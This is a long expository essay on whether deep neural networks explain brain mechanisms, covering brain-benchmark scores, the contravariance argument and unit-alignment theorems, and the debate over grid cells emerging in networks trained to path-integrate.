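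Linsley and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a "neural harmonizer", which adds a term to the training objective that pushes a network to base its decisions on the same parts of the image as people do. In the 2023 study, six networks trained with it predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the 135 others, though they still explained only 50–60% of the variance. This is good evidence that the training of standard networks, rather than their architecture, limited the fit. The size of the gain may partly depend on these particular recordings, because the neurons responded strongly to faces and heads, while the best-fitting units of standard networks often responded to the background.

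### When the "brain" is a network of known design

Researchers who rank models by linear predictivity usually want to learn something about the brain's design, such as whether it needs feedback connections, but nobody can check the answer for a real brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested the method by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they already knew.

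The study used six network architectures. Three were convolutional, and a fourth, CORnet-S, was recurrent, which means that it feeds its activity back into itself. The fifth was a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the image. The sixth, a "mixer", alternates between combining information across image patches and across features. Each network in turn stood in for the brain, with 3,000 units recorded from each layer and no noise. The candidate models included a network of the same architecture, trained on the same data from a different random start, or, for the mixer, an exact copy. These conditions are far more favourable than those of any experiment on a monkey, where the recordings are noisy, cover a tiny fraction of the neurons, and come from a system that surely matches none of the candidates.

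The right architecture got the highest score for most layers, but a wrong one did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the "brain" was ResNet18, which has no feedback, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, and a researcher who trusted the method would have concluded that the brain has recurrent connections. Han and colleagues mention earlier work that argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted neurons better, so researchers could plausibly make this mistake. Another measure, centred kernel alignment, checks whether images that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other, without fitting any weights. It gave the right architecture the highest score every time, but sometimes by a small margin.

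The researchers then tried the easier task of using the score to distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, none of which was among the candidates. Linear predictivity did not differ significantly between the two types at ten of the target layers. Even where the averages differed, the individual scores overlapped considerably, so someone who tested one network of each type could easily have picked the wrong type.

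They also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey's neurons as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. The comparison is inexact, because Brain-Score corrects for noise and the second AlexNet had none. Taken at face value, the result would mean that a monkey's brain resembles AlexNet at least as closely as a second AlexNet does. A model with the right mechanism could then score little higher than AlexNet already does.

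Han and colleagues see reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The method did better with natural images than with textures and noise, and better for deeper layers, so better experiments should help. But on real recordings, the 15 networks they ran through Brain-Score had IT scores with a standard deviation of only 0.016, despite their very different designs. V1 was the exception, and the top three networks there were VOneNets, whose first stage copies known properties of V1 neurons. Part of that match comes from the copying, so it isn't an independent success, but it shows that measurements of the real parts can improve a fit when further training on photographs doesn't.

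Other groups have also found that the top models perform about equally well. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), Storrs and colleagues found that nine different architectures all predicted responses in this region well after training and fitting. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 224 models using more than 1.8 billion regressions. Many models predicted the brain about equally well even though their internal representations clearly differed. The images a model was trained on had the largest and most consistent effect. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard ways of linking models to brains "may be too flexible".

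Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a reason for the ties. They split the activity of many networks into dimensions, or patterns of variation across images, and looked for those shared by networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The shared dimensions were also the best match for human brain scans. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little loss of similarity to the brain. If that holds generally, a high score mostly indicates that a network has learned what almost any competent image network learns. This supports Yamins and Nayebi's view that brains and networks converge, but it also means that the score depends little on whatever makes one network's mechanism different from another's.

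In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for differences using stimuli they call model metamers. They made each one by adjusting a stimulus until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound. If the network and a person discarded the same information at that stage, the person should recognise the metamer too. People often found metamers from late layers completely unrecognisable. A network's score on brain benchmarks did not reliably predict whether people could recognise its metamers. The test works because the metamers lie far outside the set of ordinary photographs, just as the input (2, 0) distinguished two exclusive-or networks that agreed on every ordinary input.

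### The argument over explanation

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case against these networks in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Their main objection is that benchmarks use large collections of images in which many features vary together, so a network can predict the brain's responses from features that merely accompany the ones the brain uses. Psychologists avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argue that the networks do badly in such experiments. In a much-discussed example, a network trained on ImageNet tends to identify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Texture and shape nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so predictions based on texture would look just as good as predictions based on shape.

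In replies published with the article, James DiCarlo and colleagues, who include several of the people behind Brain-Score, objected that the critics offered no alternative model that takes in actual images, and proposed adding the missing experiments to the benchmark. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar defence from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members don't test directly and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they do. For example, when planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Doerig and colleagues take the core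 to be the assumption that networks are the right language for theories of brain computation, and they judge the programme by whether it keeps producing new insights.

This is a reasonable defence of the approach, but it does little to support any particular network. If ImageNet classifiers are one hypothesis among many, evidence that they rely on texture counts against that hypothesis, whether or not the wider programme succeeds. DiCarlo and colleagues' offer to add experiments seems more useful, since they acknowledge that the choice of test images matters and propose a way to address it.

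In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, including Craver, think that much of the dispute comes from asking that question too broadly. They advise modellers to specify which features of the network are supposed to exist in the brain, which resembles applying Craver and Kaplan's condition for explanatory models to one feature at a time. Many people think that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, for example, though nobody thinks that the number of units in a layer corresponds to a number of neurons. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love tested the claim about layers by mapping recorded brain activity onto a network's layers and checking how it affected the network's categorisation. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it onto a late layer. This counts against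 the ordering that Yamins and Nayebi describe, and it is arguably a better test than correlating brain activity with layers, since it shows what the activity does in the network.

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) defend the networks on different grounds in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*. They suggest using a trained network to find out why a brain area is the way it is, even if the network doesn't reveal how the area works. If a property appears in networks trained for one task but not in networks trained for another, the brain may have that property because it has to do the first task. IT, for example, contains patches devoted to faces. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained networks on both faces and objects, and found that the networks developed largely distinct systems for the two without being designed to. This suggests that separation is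 a good way to recognise both, whatever the biological details. People are also unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, and networks have the same weakness if they were trained to identify faces, but not if they were trained only to recognise objects.

This kind of argument depends on a contrast between tasks, which the face studies provide. The original claim about IT is weaker on this count. Networks trained without labels fit the ventral stream about as well as classifiers do, so a classifier's good fit doesn't establish that IT exists to classify objects. Even a sound answer to a "why" question doesn't show what the mechanism is, just as it didn't for the exclusive-or networks. Kanwisher and colleagues' proposal therefore gives the networks a real use in neuroscience, but it differs from the purpose for which Bowers and colleagues say the networks fail.

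### The benchmark in 2026

By 2026 the comparison had spread well beyond electrode recordings from monkeys. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf's eight datasets also include human brain scans from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recordings from EEG and MEG, which pick up the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. In all eight, the networks' fit to the brain data levelled off with more training. Architecture made a large difference at small scales, with the recurrent CORnet-S doing especially well after little training, but the differences shrank as training increased. Training the networks partly on brain recordings helped only slightly, raising one transformer's average score from 0.529 to 0.535.

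The largest gains came from using more images to fit the weights between network and brain, which leaves the network itself unchanged. The more images Gokce and colleagues used, the higher the score, and for four of the datasets the fitted curve tends towards a perfect score of 1. A more elaborate mapping between network and brain, which shares most of its parameters between subjects, raised the average from 0.516 to 0.527. The plateau that networks reach with more training is therefore not a fixed limit on how well they can predict the brain, since some of the missing accuracy comes from the fitting. This also makes it harder to treat a score as a measure of the network alone, because it depends on how much brain data the modeller had and how they used it. Gokce and colleagues state that better prediction "alone does not establish mechanistic correspondence".

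Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, clarify how much a high score shows by measuring how well one person's brain predicts another's. They scored 47 networks on scans of ten people who watched about 1,100 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from unlabelled video, came first overall. For most brain regions, several other networks effectively tied with the best one, including some with quite different designs and training. On linear predictivity, the usual score, the best networks equalled or beat the predictions made from another person's brain in almost every region. Networks have an advantage in this comparison because their activity, unlike a brain scan, contains no noise. The result still means that linear predictivity can no longer show which of the leading networks is most like a brain.

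Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. They take one region in one person, such as V4, and measure how closely its activity resembles that of each visual region in another person. The resulting profile of high and low similarities hardly changes from one pair of people to the next. A network layer that really resembles V4 should have the same profile, resembling the other regions only as much as V4 does. The researchers calculated this mainly with representational similarity analysis, which compares the pairs of videos that two systems treat as alike, because that measure had not reached its limit. Even top-ranked networks often failed, and networks that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on the new test. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the ordinary score may be enough for choosing a network to predict brain activity, but that a claim about shared computation needs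 stronger evidence. Their test still compares patterns of activity without changing anything in the brain or the network, so a network that passed would be a better candidate for the mechanism, but researchers would have to intervene to find out whether it was the right one.

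## The argument that hard tasks leave few possible mechanisms

Many networks of different designs predict activity in the visual cortex about equally well. Critics conclude that the score can't be used to identify a mechanism, but defenders of the networks can offer another explanation. If object recognition is so hard that very few mechanisms can do it, the networks may score alike because they and the brain have all arrived at roughly the same one. Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist, set out this argument in two companion papers. Yamins and Aran Nayebi have since proved theorems that support part of it.

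### What a mechanistic model can leave out

Cao and Yamins (2021), in the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept Kaplan and Craver's view that the parts of an explanatory model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. But they point out that experimenters already ignore most of the biology when they record only how often neurons fire, and that a network whose units stand for firing rates leaves out much of the same detail. They propose two tests for deciding which simplifications are acceptable.

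The model has to run, producing the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram with one box for each visual area fails this requirement because nobody can put an image into it and get an answer out. The model must also map onto a brain in the same way as one animal's brain maps onto another's. No two monkeys have matching sets of neurons, so predicting a neuron in one monkey from recordings in another usually takes a weighted sum of many neurons. Cao and Yamins argue that a modeller may therefore use a weighted sum to map a network onto a monkey's brain, but nothing more flexible.

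A model can predict accurately and still fail Cao and Yamins's criteria. In one of their examples, a seven-layer network reproduced the electrical behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, but nothing inside the cell corresponded to the seven layers. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes the criteria as a relaxation of Kaplan and Craver's condition, whereas Cao and Yamins think the criteria probably rule out more models. Both descriptions have some merit, since the criteria are more relaxed about what counts as a part and stricter about what the model has to do.

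When Cao and Yamins wrote their paper, the best networks' predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the responses of neurons in IT, and unpublished data suggested a correlation of about 0.8 between animals. Using the similarity between individuals as the standard for models is now a problem, because several quite different networks predict a person's brain scans as well as another person's brain does. Either these networks all share the brain's mechanism at this level of abstraction, or the weighted sums used to map them to the brain are too flexible. Cao and Yamins allowed for the second possibility by saying that the right mapping is the strictest one that works between animals, whatever that turns out to be.

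Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, tested ways of predicting one network's units from another's. They used a population of artificial "animals", which were networks with the same design, trained from different random starts. Pairing individual units worked badly even between these networks, and weighted sums of the units' outputs did only moderately well. However, the totals that units compute before applying their non-linear function were close to linearly related. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the function, fitted a weighted sum and applied the function again. This predicted the other network better and also distinguished layers better, so a mapping can become more accurate without becoming less discriminating.

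### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a huge variety of networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Under what they call the *contravariance principle*, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two of them are more likely to resemble each other. They compare this to how fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals.

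They also argue that the networks' success would otherwise be a kind of miracle. The classifiers that predicted the responses of IT neurons had not been trained on neural data. Even an idealised model given the correct category of every object predicted those responses less well, so the match can't come only from the brain and the network assigning objects to the same categories.

Neuroscientists usually simplify an experimental task so that they can understand it thoroughly. Cao and Yamins instead recommend hard, realistic tasks, because an easy task may have many solutions that are nothing like the animal's.

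Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. It follows that A has no more solutions than B, and they call this principle a tautology. But A's solutions need not be more alike, because a small set can be as varied as a large one. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that a few very different solutions amount to more degeneracy than many nearly identical ones. It also describes a rival expectation, that demanding tasks engage the whole circuit and so have the most degeneracy, and leaves the question to be settled by measurement. Cao and Yamins accept that evolutionary accident or developmental constraints may explain some features of brains better than any task does.

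### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi replace "similar" with two exact definitions. Let z_A(x) be the list of totals that the units in one layer of network A compute for input x, before applying ReLU, and let z_B(x) be the same for network B. The layers are *weakly aligned* if

z_B(x) = T · z_A(x) + a for every input x

where T is a fixed table of weights that loses no information and a is a list of constants. A mapping of this form is called affine. Linear predictivity looks for something similar, but in practice it finds only an approximate match. The layers are *strongly aligned* if the units can be paired off so that each unit in B is a rescaled copy of its partner in A:

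z_B,i(x) = α · z_A,j(x), with α not zero

The first theorem shows that, for units that the task needs, weak alignment is as demanding as the stronger condition, even though its definition would allow every unit in B to be a blend of fifty units in A. A ReLU unit is *used* if its total is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. (The ReLU has no effect on a unit whose total is always positive.) Yamins and Nayebi measure the task's difficulty by m(ε), the smallest number of used units in the layer with which any network of the given architecture can reduce its error on the task to ε.

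Suppose that A and B are weakly aligned at one layer and also at the next, that A's error is at most ε, and that A's layer has d units. Then

share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m(ε) / d

If the task requires 60 used units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of A's units have a partner. If the layer is widened to 1,000 units and the task still requires only 60, the guaranteed minimum falls to 6%. The actual share may be higher, because every used unit has a partner, even if the task didn't require that unit.

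The proof depends on the bend in ReLU's graph at zero. If an image changes gradually until one of A's used units switches on, the next layer's activity starts to change at a different rate, which puts a kink in its graph. An affine mapping can stretch, rotate or shift the graph, but it can't create a kink or, if it loses no information, remove one. Since the next layers are weakly aligned, B's next layer must have a kink for exactly the same images. Only a unit in B crossing zero can cause it, so B must have a unit whose total is zero wherever the total of A's unit is zero. Within the layer, both totals are affine functions of z_A, and two such functions that are zero in the same places must be multiples of each other. The unit in B is therefore a rescaled copy of the one in A.

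Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which units count as partners if they match closely enough:

share with a partner ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the typical errors of the affine mappings at the two layers, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which B's weights can magnify an error between those layers. The constant κ depends on the set of networks considered and on how close a match has to be. Suppose that m(ε) is 60, d is 100 and the sum in brackets is 2. If κ is 0.5, at least 44% of the units have partners. If κ is 0.25, the formula gives −4%, so it doesn't guarantee that any unit has a partner. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated κ for any real network, so nobody knows which of these cases is typical.

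### Working backwards from the output

The first theorem assumes that two neighbouring layers are already aligned. Yamins and Nayebi's other main result, *zippering*, assumes alignment only at the final layer. The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues saw in their artificial animals. Networks from different random starts became less similar at each non-linear step and more similar again at the next weighted sum, as the teeth of a zip part and rejoin.

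The theorem also requires the networks to be *minimal*, meaning that no layer contains redundant units. Each total in the final layer is a weighted sum of bent functions, one for each unit in the layer before. If A and B produce the same sums and neither has a redundant bend, the bends must match, so the units in the earlier layer match too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input. The reasoning fails only for combinations of weights that happen to cancel out, and Yamins and Nayebi prove that these make up a vanishingly small part of all possible combinations. They had long suspected that such a theorem was true and found the key steps of the proof with help from ChatGPT-5.5-Pro.

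In the approximate version, errors can multiply on the way back. If e is the mismatch at the final layer, L is the most that an error can grow in one backward step (taken here as the same for every step), and θ is the required accuracy of a match, then k steps back

share with a partner ≥ 1 − e²L^(2k) / ((1 − θ)²d)

With e = 0.1, L = 3, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, the formula guarantees that at least 91% of units have partners one layer back and at least 19% two layers back, but it gives no guarantee for three layers back. L may also be large in practice. Yamins and Nayebi explain the zip pattern by arguing that each weighted sum shrinks the differences between networks, and that the more a step shrinks a difference, the more it can grow when one reasons backwards.

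The theorem also assumes that the two networks' final layers compute the same thing up to an affine mapping, which is a stronger condition than giving the same answers. A classifier scores every category and answers with the highest, so two classifiers can name every image correctly while producing very different scores. The exclusive-or networks agreed on every answer but had no hidden units in common. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that performing well on a hard task forces individual units to match, but the theorem does not establish whether hard tasks align the final layers in the first place. Only experiments can answer that question.

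### Whether brains and large networks meet the conditions

If the conditions held, the theorems would answer most of the mechanists' objections. Matched units in successive layers would affect one another in corresponding ways, which is close to what Kaplan and Craver ask for. The evidence from brains falls far short of meeting the conditions. The best classifiers leave much of the variance in IT unexplained, and the proof requires the layers to agree over a continuous range of inputs, not just on a few thousand photographs. The theorems also concern the units' totals, whereas the electrodes in these experiments record firing, which corresponds to the units' outputs. Thobani and colleagues compare the totals to the voltage changes that other neurons cause in a neuron, which are hard to measure.

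The main theorems cover networks in which activity passes from layer to layer through ReLU or a smoothed version of it. But the visual cortex has feedback connections, and its neurons only roughly follow such a rule. Yamins and Nayebi think the ideas will probably extend to recurrent networks. They have already extended the ideas to transformers, where individual units must match in some components but not in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

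Minimality is perhaps the most doubtful condition, since engineers routinely build networks with far more weights than they need. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m(ε) should be compared with the width of a layer, not the number of weights. They note that the layers of a standard vision transformer are only 768 or 3,072 units wide, which isn't large for the variety of images it has to handle. They also argue that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This is reasonable but indirect. They recommend a more direct test, which is to narrow a layer or remove its units until performance drops. For brains, they speculate that evolution favours minimal solutions because these save energy.

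The main text of their paper contains no new experiments, but it cites a large test of the principle, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering the latest signal on several channels or comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. On harder tasks, networks from different random starts became more alike in how their activity changed over time, but less alike in their weights. They also behaved more consistently on trials longer than those in training.

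Huang and colleagues regard this as support for contravariance, and the result for activity does favour it. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the differences in weights to reordered, rescaled and redundant units. But Huang and colleagues' measure already allows for reordering, and their units used tanh, which doesn't permit rescaling except for a change of sign. That leaves redundant units as a large part of the explanation, in which case the networks weren't minimal. The study's closest measure to weak alignment, which ignores affine differences between representations, didn't follow the same pattern as its measure of activity over time.

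Huang and colleagues also found that larger networks were more alike in every respect they emphasised. This supports the hope that big models will converge, but a shortage of solutions can't explain it. A large network can do anything a small one can by leaving some units idle, so it has more possible solutions, and training must favour some of them over others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) demonstrates this with experiments that penalised each new network if its activity resembled that of earlier ones. The new networks still learned the standard neuroscience tasks they were given, but in a different way. Ordinary networks tended to hold information in stable patterns of activity, while the alternatives kept it in patterns that changed continually. The alternative networks sometimes did better under difficult conditions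 outside their training. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several distinct internal structures among networks trained in the same way on one task, even without such a penalty.

Cao and Yamins could fairly answer that these tasks are much easier than object recognition. Still, trained networks may agree because of a bias in the training method that the brain doesn't share, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the brain than the principle suggests.

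The theory does help answer one finding that seemed to count against the networks. Some networks that tied on linear predictivity differed sharply on a test based on representational similarity analysis. Yamins and Nayebi show that this measure changes if one network merely has more copies of certain units, and that it can also change if the recorded neurons are an uneven sample. They propose ways to correct for the copies. If the networks still differed after the correction, duplicated units could not explain the difference.

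### Which biological details matter

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, begin with a problem for any argument based on the task alone. Many neural networks can in principle solve a task by any algorithm, so it is puzzling that trained networks ever learn the one the brain uses. They suggest that the task, the type of network and a few biological facts together narrow the choice of algorithm. They think most other biological details help neurons run whatever algorithm they are running. Similarly, the way the silicon in a computer chip is treated is vital but doesn't favour one program over another, whereas the size of the computer's memory limits which programs it can run.

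They emphasise that firing rates can't be negative and that firing and strong connections use energy. Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, u and v, each between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, adding a baseline of 1 keeps its rate from going negative. If instead the neurons represent (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which carry the same information, each needs a baseline of about 1.41, so the average firing rate is 41% higher. Representing one quantity per neuron therefore saves energy. This advantage depends on the possible pairs (u, v) filling a square. If they filled a circle, both schemes would need the same baseline.

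These energy costs can also affect which algorithm a network learns. In one version of exclusive-or, a third input also reveals the answer. When that input's values for the two answers are far apart, trained networks rely on it and represent the four cases with two hidden units. When the values are close together, the networks use a separate unit for each case. The researchers who discovered this thought it happened because networks learn one solution faster than the other. Whittington and Dorrell show that energy costs would produce the same switch.

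They also cite older models that leave out spikes, dendrites and ion channels but still account for the activity of single neurons, including a model of how dopamine neurons signal unexpected rewards. If they are right, a modeller can ignore most of a neuron's chemistry and still find the algorithm. But knowing the task isn't enough to identify the algorithm. On the same kind of memory task, ordinary recurrent networks learn a solution like one found in the prefrontal cortex, while networks with a separate memory store learn one like that of the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. The modeller therefore needs anatomical or physiological evidence of which type of network a brain region is.

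Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the precise timing of spikes, and admit that nobody knows exactly which kinds of energy use the brain minimises. They describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing the brain's algorithm, and nobody knows the algorithm for vision, the main example in Cao and Yamins's argument. Most of Whittington and Dorrell's evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex and from the regions that animals use to navigate.

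## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Animals keep track of where they are partly by *path integration*, adding up their own movements. It lets a rat that has wandered in the dark run home in a roughly straight line. Each new position is the old one plus velocity multiplied by time, and researchers can train a network to do this calculation. They also know a good deal about the neurons that probably do it in the brain, so they can check whether a trained network does it the way the brain does.

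Torkel Hafting and colleagues discovered *grid cells* in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, an area that sends signals to the hippocampus. A *place cell* in the hippocampus typically fires in one or a few spots in a room, whereas a grid cell fires in many spots, which form a hexagonal lattice where each has six equally distant neighbours. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four features for a theory to explain. One is the lattice itself. Another is that grid cells form *modules*, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The third is that each animal has a handful of modules with different spacings. The fourth is the existence of *conjunctive cells*, which fire on a module's lattice but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

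A simplified example shows why modules suit path integration. Suppose a corridor has 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. Twelve place cells could represent them, one each. Seven grid cells can do the same if they form two modules. In the first, three cells fire in turn, each at every third position, and in the second, four cells fire in turn, each at every fourth. Position 7, for example, is the only one where the second cell of the first module and the last cell of the second are both active. Wherever the animal is, a step forward moves the activity in each module to the next cell. Cells that fired at irregular places could also represent many positions with few neurons, but the brain would have to learn separately how each combination of active cells should change after a step.

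Some experimental evidence supports this role. Removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region in mice disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, thought there was little direct evidence, because it is hard to disturb grid cells without disturbing their neighbours.

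### Grid-like units in trained networks

In 2018 two groups trained recurrent networks to path-integrate and examined how the units responded to position. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei gave their networks a simulated animal's velocity and trained them to output its coordinates. Some hidden units became active in grid-like patterns, though the lattices were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to output the activity of simulated place cells, and reported that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Neither group had built a lattice into its network, so the results seemed to show why the brain has grid cells, just as networks trained on faces and objects seemed to show why the visual cortex has face patches.

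Sorscher's group found that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, and that they usually froze when the simulated animal walked past the edge of its training arena. In a simpler recurrent network, switching to ReLU units, which can't have negative activity, produced very regular hexagonal grids, and adding a mild penalty on large weights let the network keep tracking position outside the arena. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) had already offered a mathematical theory of why such patterns appear. In 2021 Aran Nayebi, Daniel Yamins and others used networks of this kind to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and the best networks predicted them almost as well as recordings from other mice did.

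Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test how generally grid cells appear. Each network received a starting position and a sequence of velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. The researchers varied the architecture, type of unit, training algorithm, random initialisation and *target signal*, the form in which the network had to report its position. They counted a network as successful if its error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry.

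Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but fewer than 10% of the successful ones had a possible grid cell. This percentage depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it doesn't measure how likely an arbitrary path-integrating system is to have grid cells. If anything, it overestimates that likelihood, because the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

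Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the target signal. They did not develop in networks trained to output their position as x and y coordinates, as a distance and an angle, or as the activity of place cells with bell-shaped (Gaussian) fields. They did develop when the target place cells had an inhibitory surround, so that each cell was most active at the centre of its field and suppressed in a ring around it. Networks learned to track position with all of these targets, so path integration alone could not account for the grids.

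Even the networks with grids lacked some features of real grid cells. Almost all had a single module, and its spacing grew with the width the researchers chose for the target fields, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the target cells more realistic by giving them several fields of different sizes, the grid cells disappeared, although the networks tracked position just as accurately.

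This makes it puzzling that networks of the same kind had predicted the mouse recordings so well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the regression did well because the networks' activity varied in many ways, which gave the regression more patterns to combine. They measured this variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one dimension of the activity. The ratio is 100 if 100 dimensions vary equally and close to 1 if one dimension accounts for nearly all the variance. Networks with higher ratios had better prediction scores. They warned that this was not strong evidence, though two other groups found similar relationships in vision and hearing.

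### Why the target signal produces a lattice

Modellers usually create the inhibitory surround by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one, which gives a *difference of Gaussians*. Sorscher and colleagues worked out why this leads to grids. Take one hidden unit, and let g be the list of its activity levels at every position in the room, scaled to have length 1. Let P be a table of the target activity of every place cell at every position. If the unit's output weights are as good as possible, the error in reconstructing P is

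‖P − g·gᵀP‖² = constant − gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ

The table Σ gives the similarity of the place-cell activity at each pair of positions. The error is smallest when the unit's pattern g makes gᵀΣg as large as possible.

If identical place fields cover the room evenly, the similarity between two positions depends only on how far apart they are and in what direction. Standard Fourier analysis then shows that the best patterns are waves, which look like parallel stripes of activity across the room. A wave's value of gᵀΣg is proportional to its power in the shape of a single place field, meaning the square of

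A_E·exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − A_I·exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

Here k is the wave's frequency, σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the narrow and wide bell curves, and A_E and A_I are their volumes. The wave with the most power dominates. The following values are for σ_I = 2σ_E and A_E = 1, with k in units of 1/σ_E.

| Frequency k | Narrow curve alone | Difference, equal volumes | Difference, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
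| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the narrow curve alone, the dominant frequency is k = 0, so the unit is equally active everywhere. Subtracting a wide curve of equal volume cancels this constant pattern. Neither curve contains much fine detail, so an intermediate frequency dominates, and the unit's activity rises and falls across the room at regular intervals. If the curves have equal heights rather than equal volumes, the wide one has four times the volume, the constant pattern doesn't cancel, and k = 0 dominates again.

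Schaeffer and colleagues found that the papers by Sorscher's group and by Nayebi and colleagues had not reported this detail. Both papers described curves of equal height, but their code used a *difference of softmaxes*. A softmax rescales the activity of all the place cells so that it adds up to 1, which makes the volumes roughly equal. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as published, no grids appeared. They also tried many other height ratios, focusing on the range where the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 networks was as grid-like as those trained with softmaxes, and two others with the same settings but different random starts were not.

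In a two-dimensional room, waves of the winning frequency work equally well in every direction, so without further constraints the network learns irregular mixtures of them. Requiring activity to be nonnegative favours a hexagonal mixture, because its troughs are shallow relative to its peaks. Three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3, whereas two at right angles give a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Sorscher and colleagues explain Cueva and Wei's result by noting that if the place fields are wide compared with the room, only a few waves parallel to the walls fit, and the grid is square.

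This derivation does not use velocity. Sorscher and colleagues also trained a network that did no path integration, and it learned hexagonal grids from the same kind of place cells.

### The reply and the rebuttals

Sorscher's group, with Nayebi and Yamins among the co-authors, replied in November 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the group argued that the theory already covered the new findings and that, with the right settings, ordinary Gaussian targets could also produce grids. The group also reported that grids still formed when the width of the target fields varied from 11 to 13 cm, whereas Schaeffer had said that 12 cm worked well but 11 and 13 cm did not.

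Schaeffer and colleagues examined the new code for Gaussian targets. It used a more complex architecture and dropout, which switched off half of the units in one layer at random during training. It produced square lattices, which disappeared when the researchers removed the dropout or changed the training algorithm, although the network still tracked position well. They also repeated their tests with field widths from 8 to 20 cm and networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that grids depended heavily on the width. They also found that ReLU units made square lattices more common as well as hexagonal ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

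Dorrell and Whittington point out that the brain could have the right settings, so sensitivity to them doesn't refute the theory. They see the inhibitory surround as a more serious problem, because nobody has observed it in real place cells, which fit an ordinary bell curve better. The theory could be read as predicting that the surround exists in some form, but there is currently no evidence for it.

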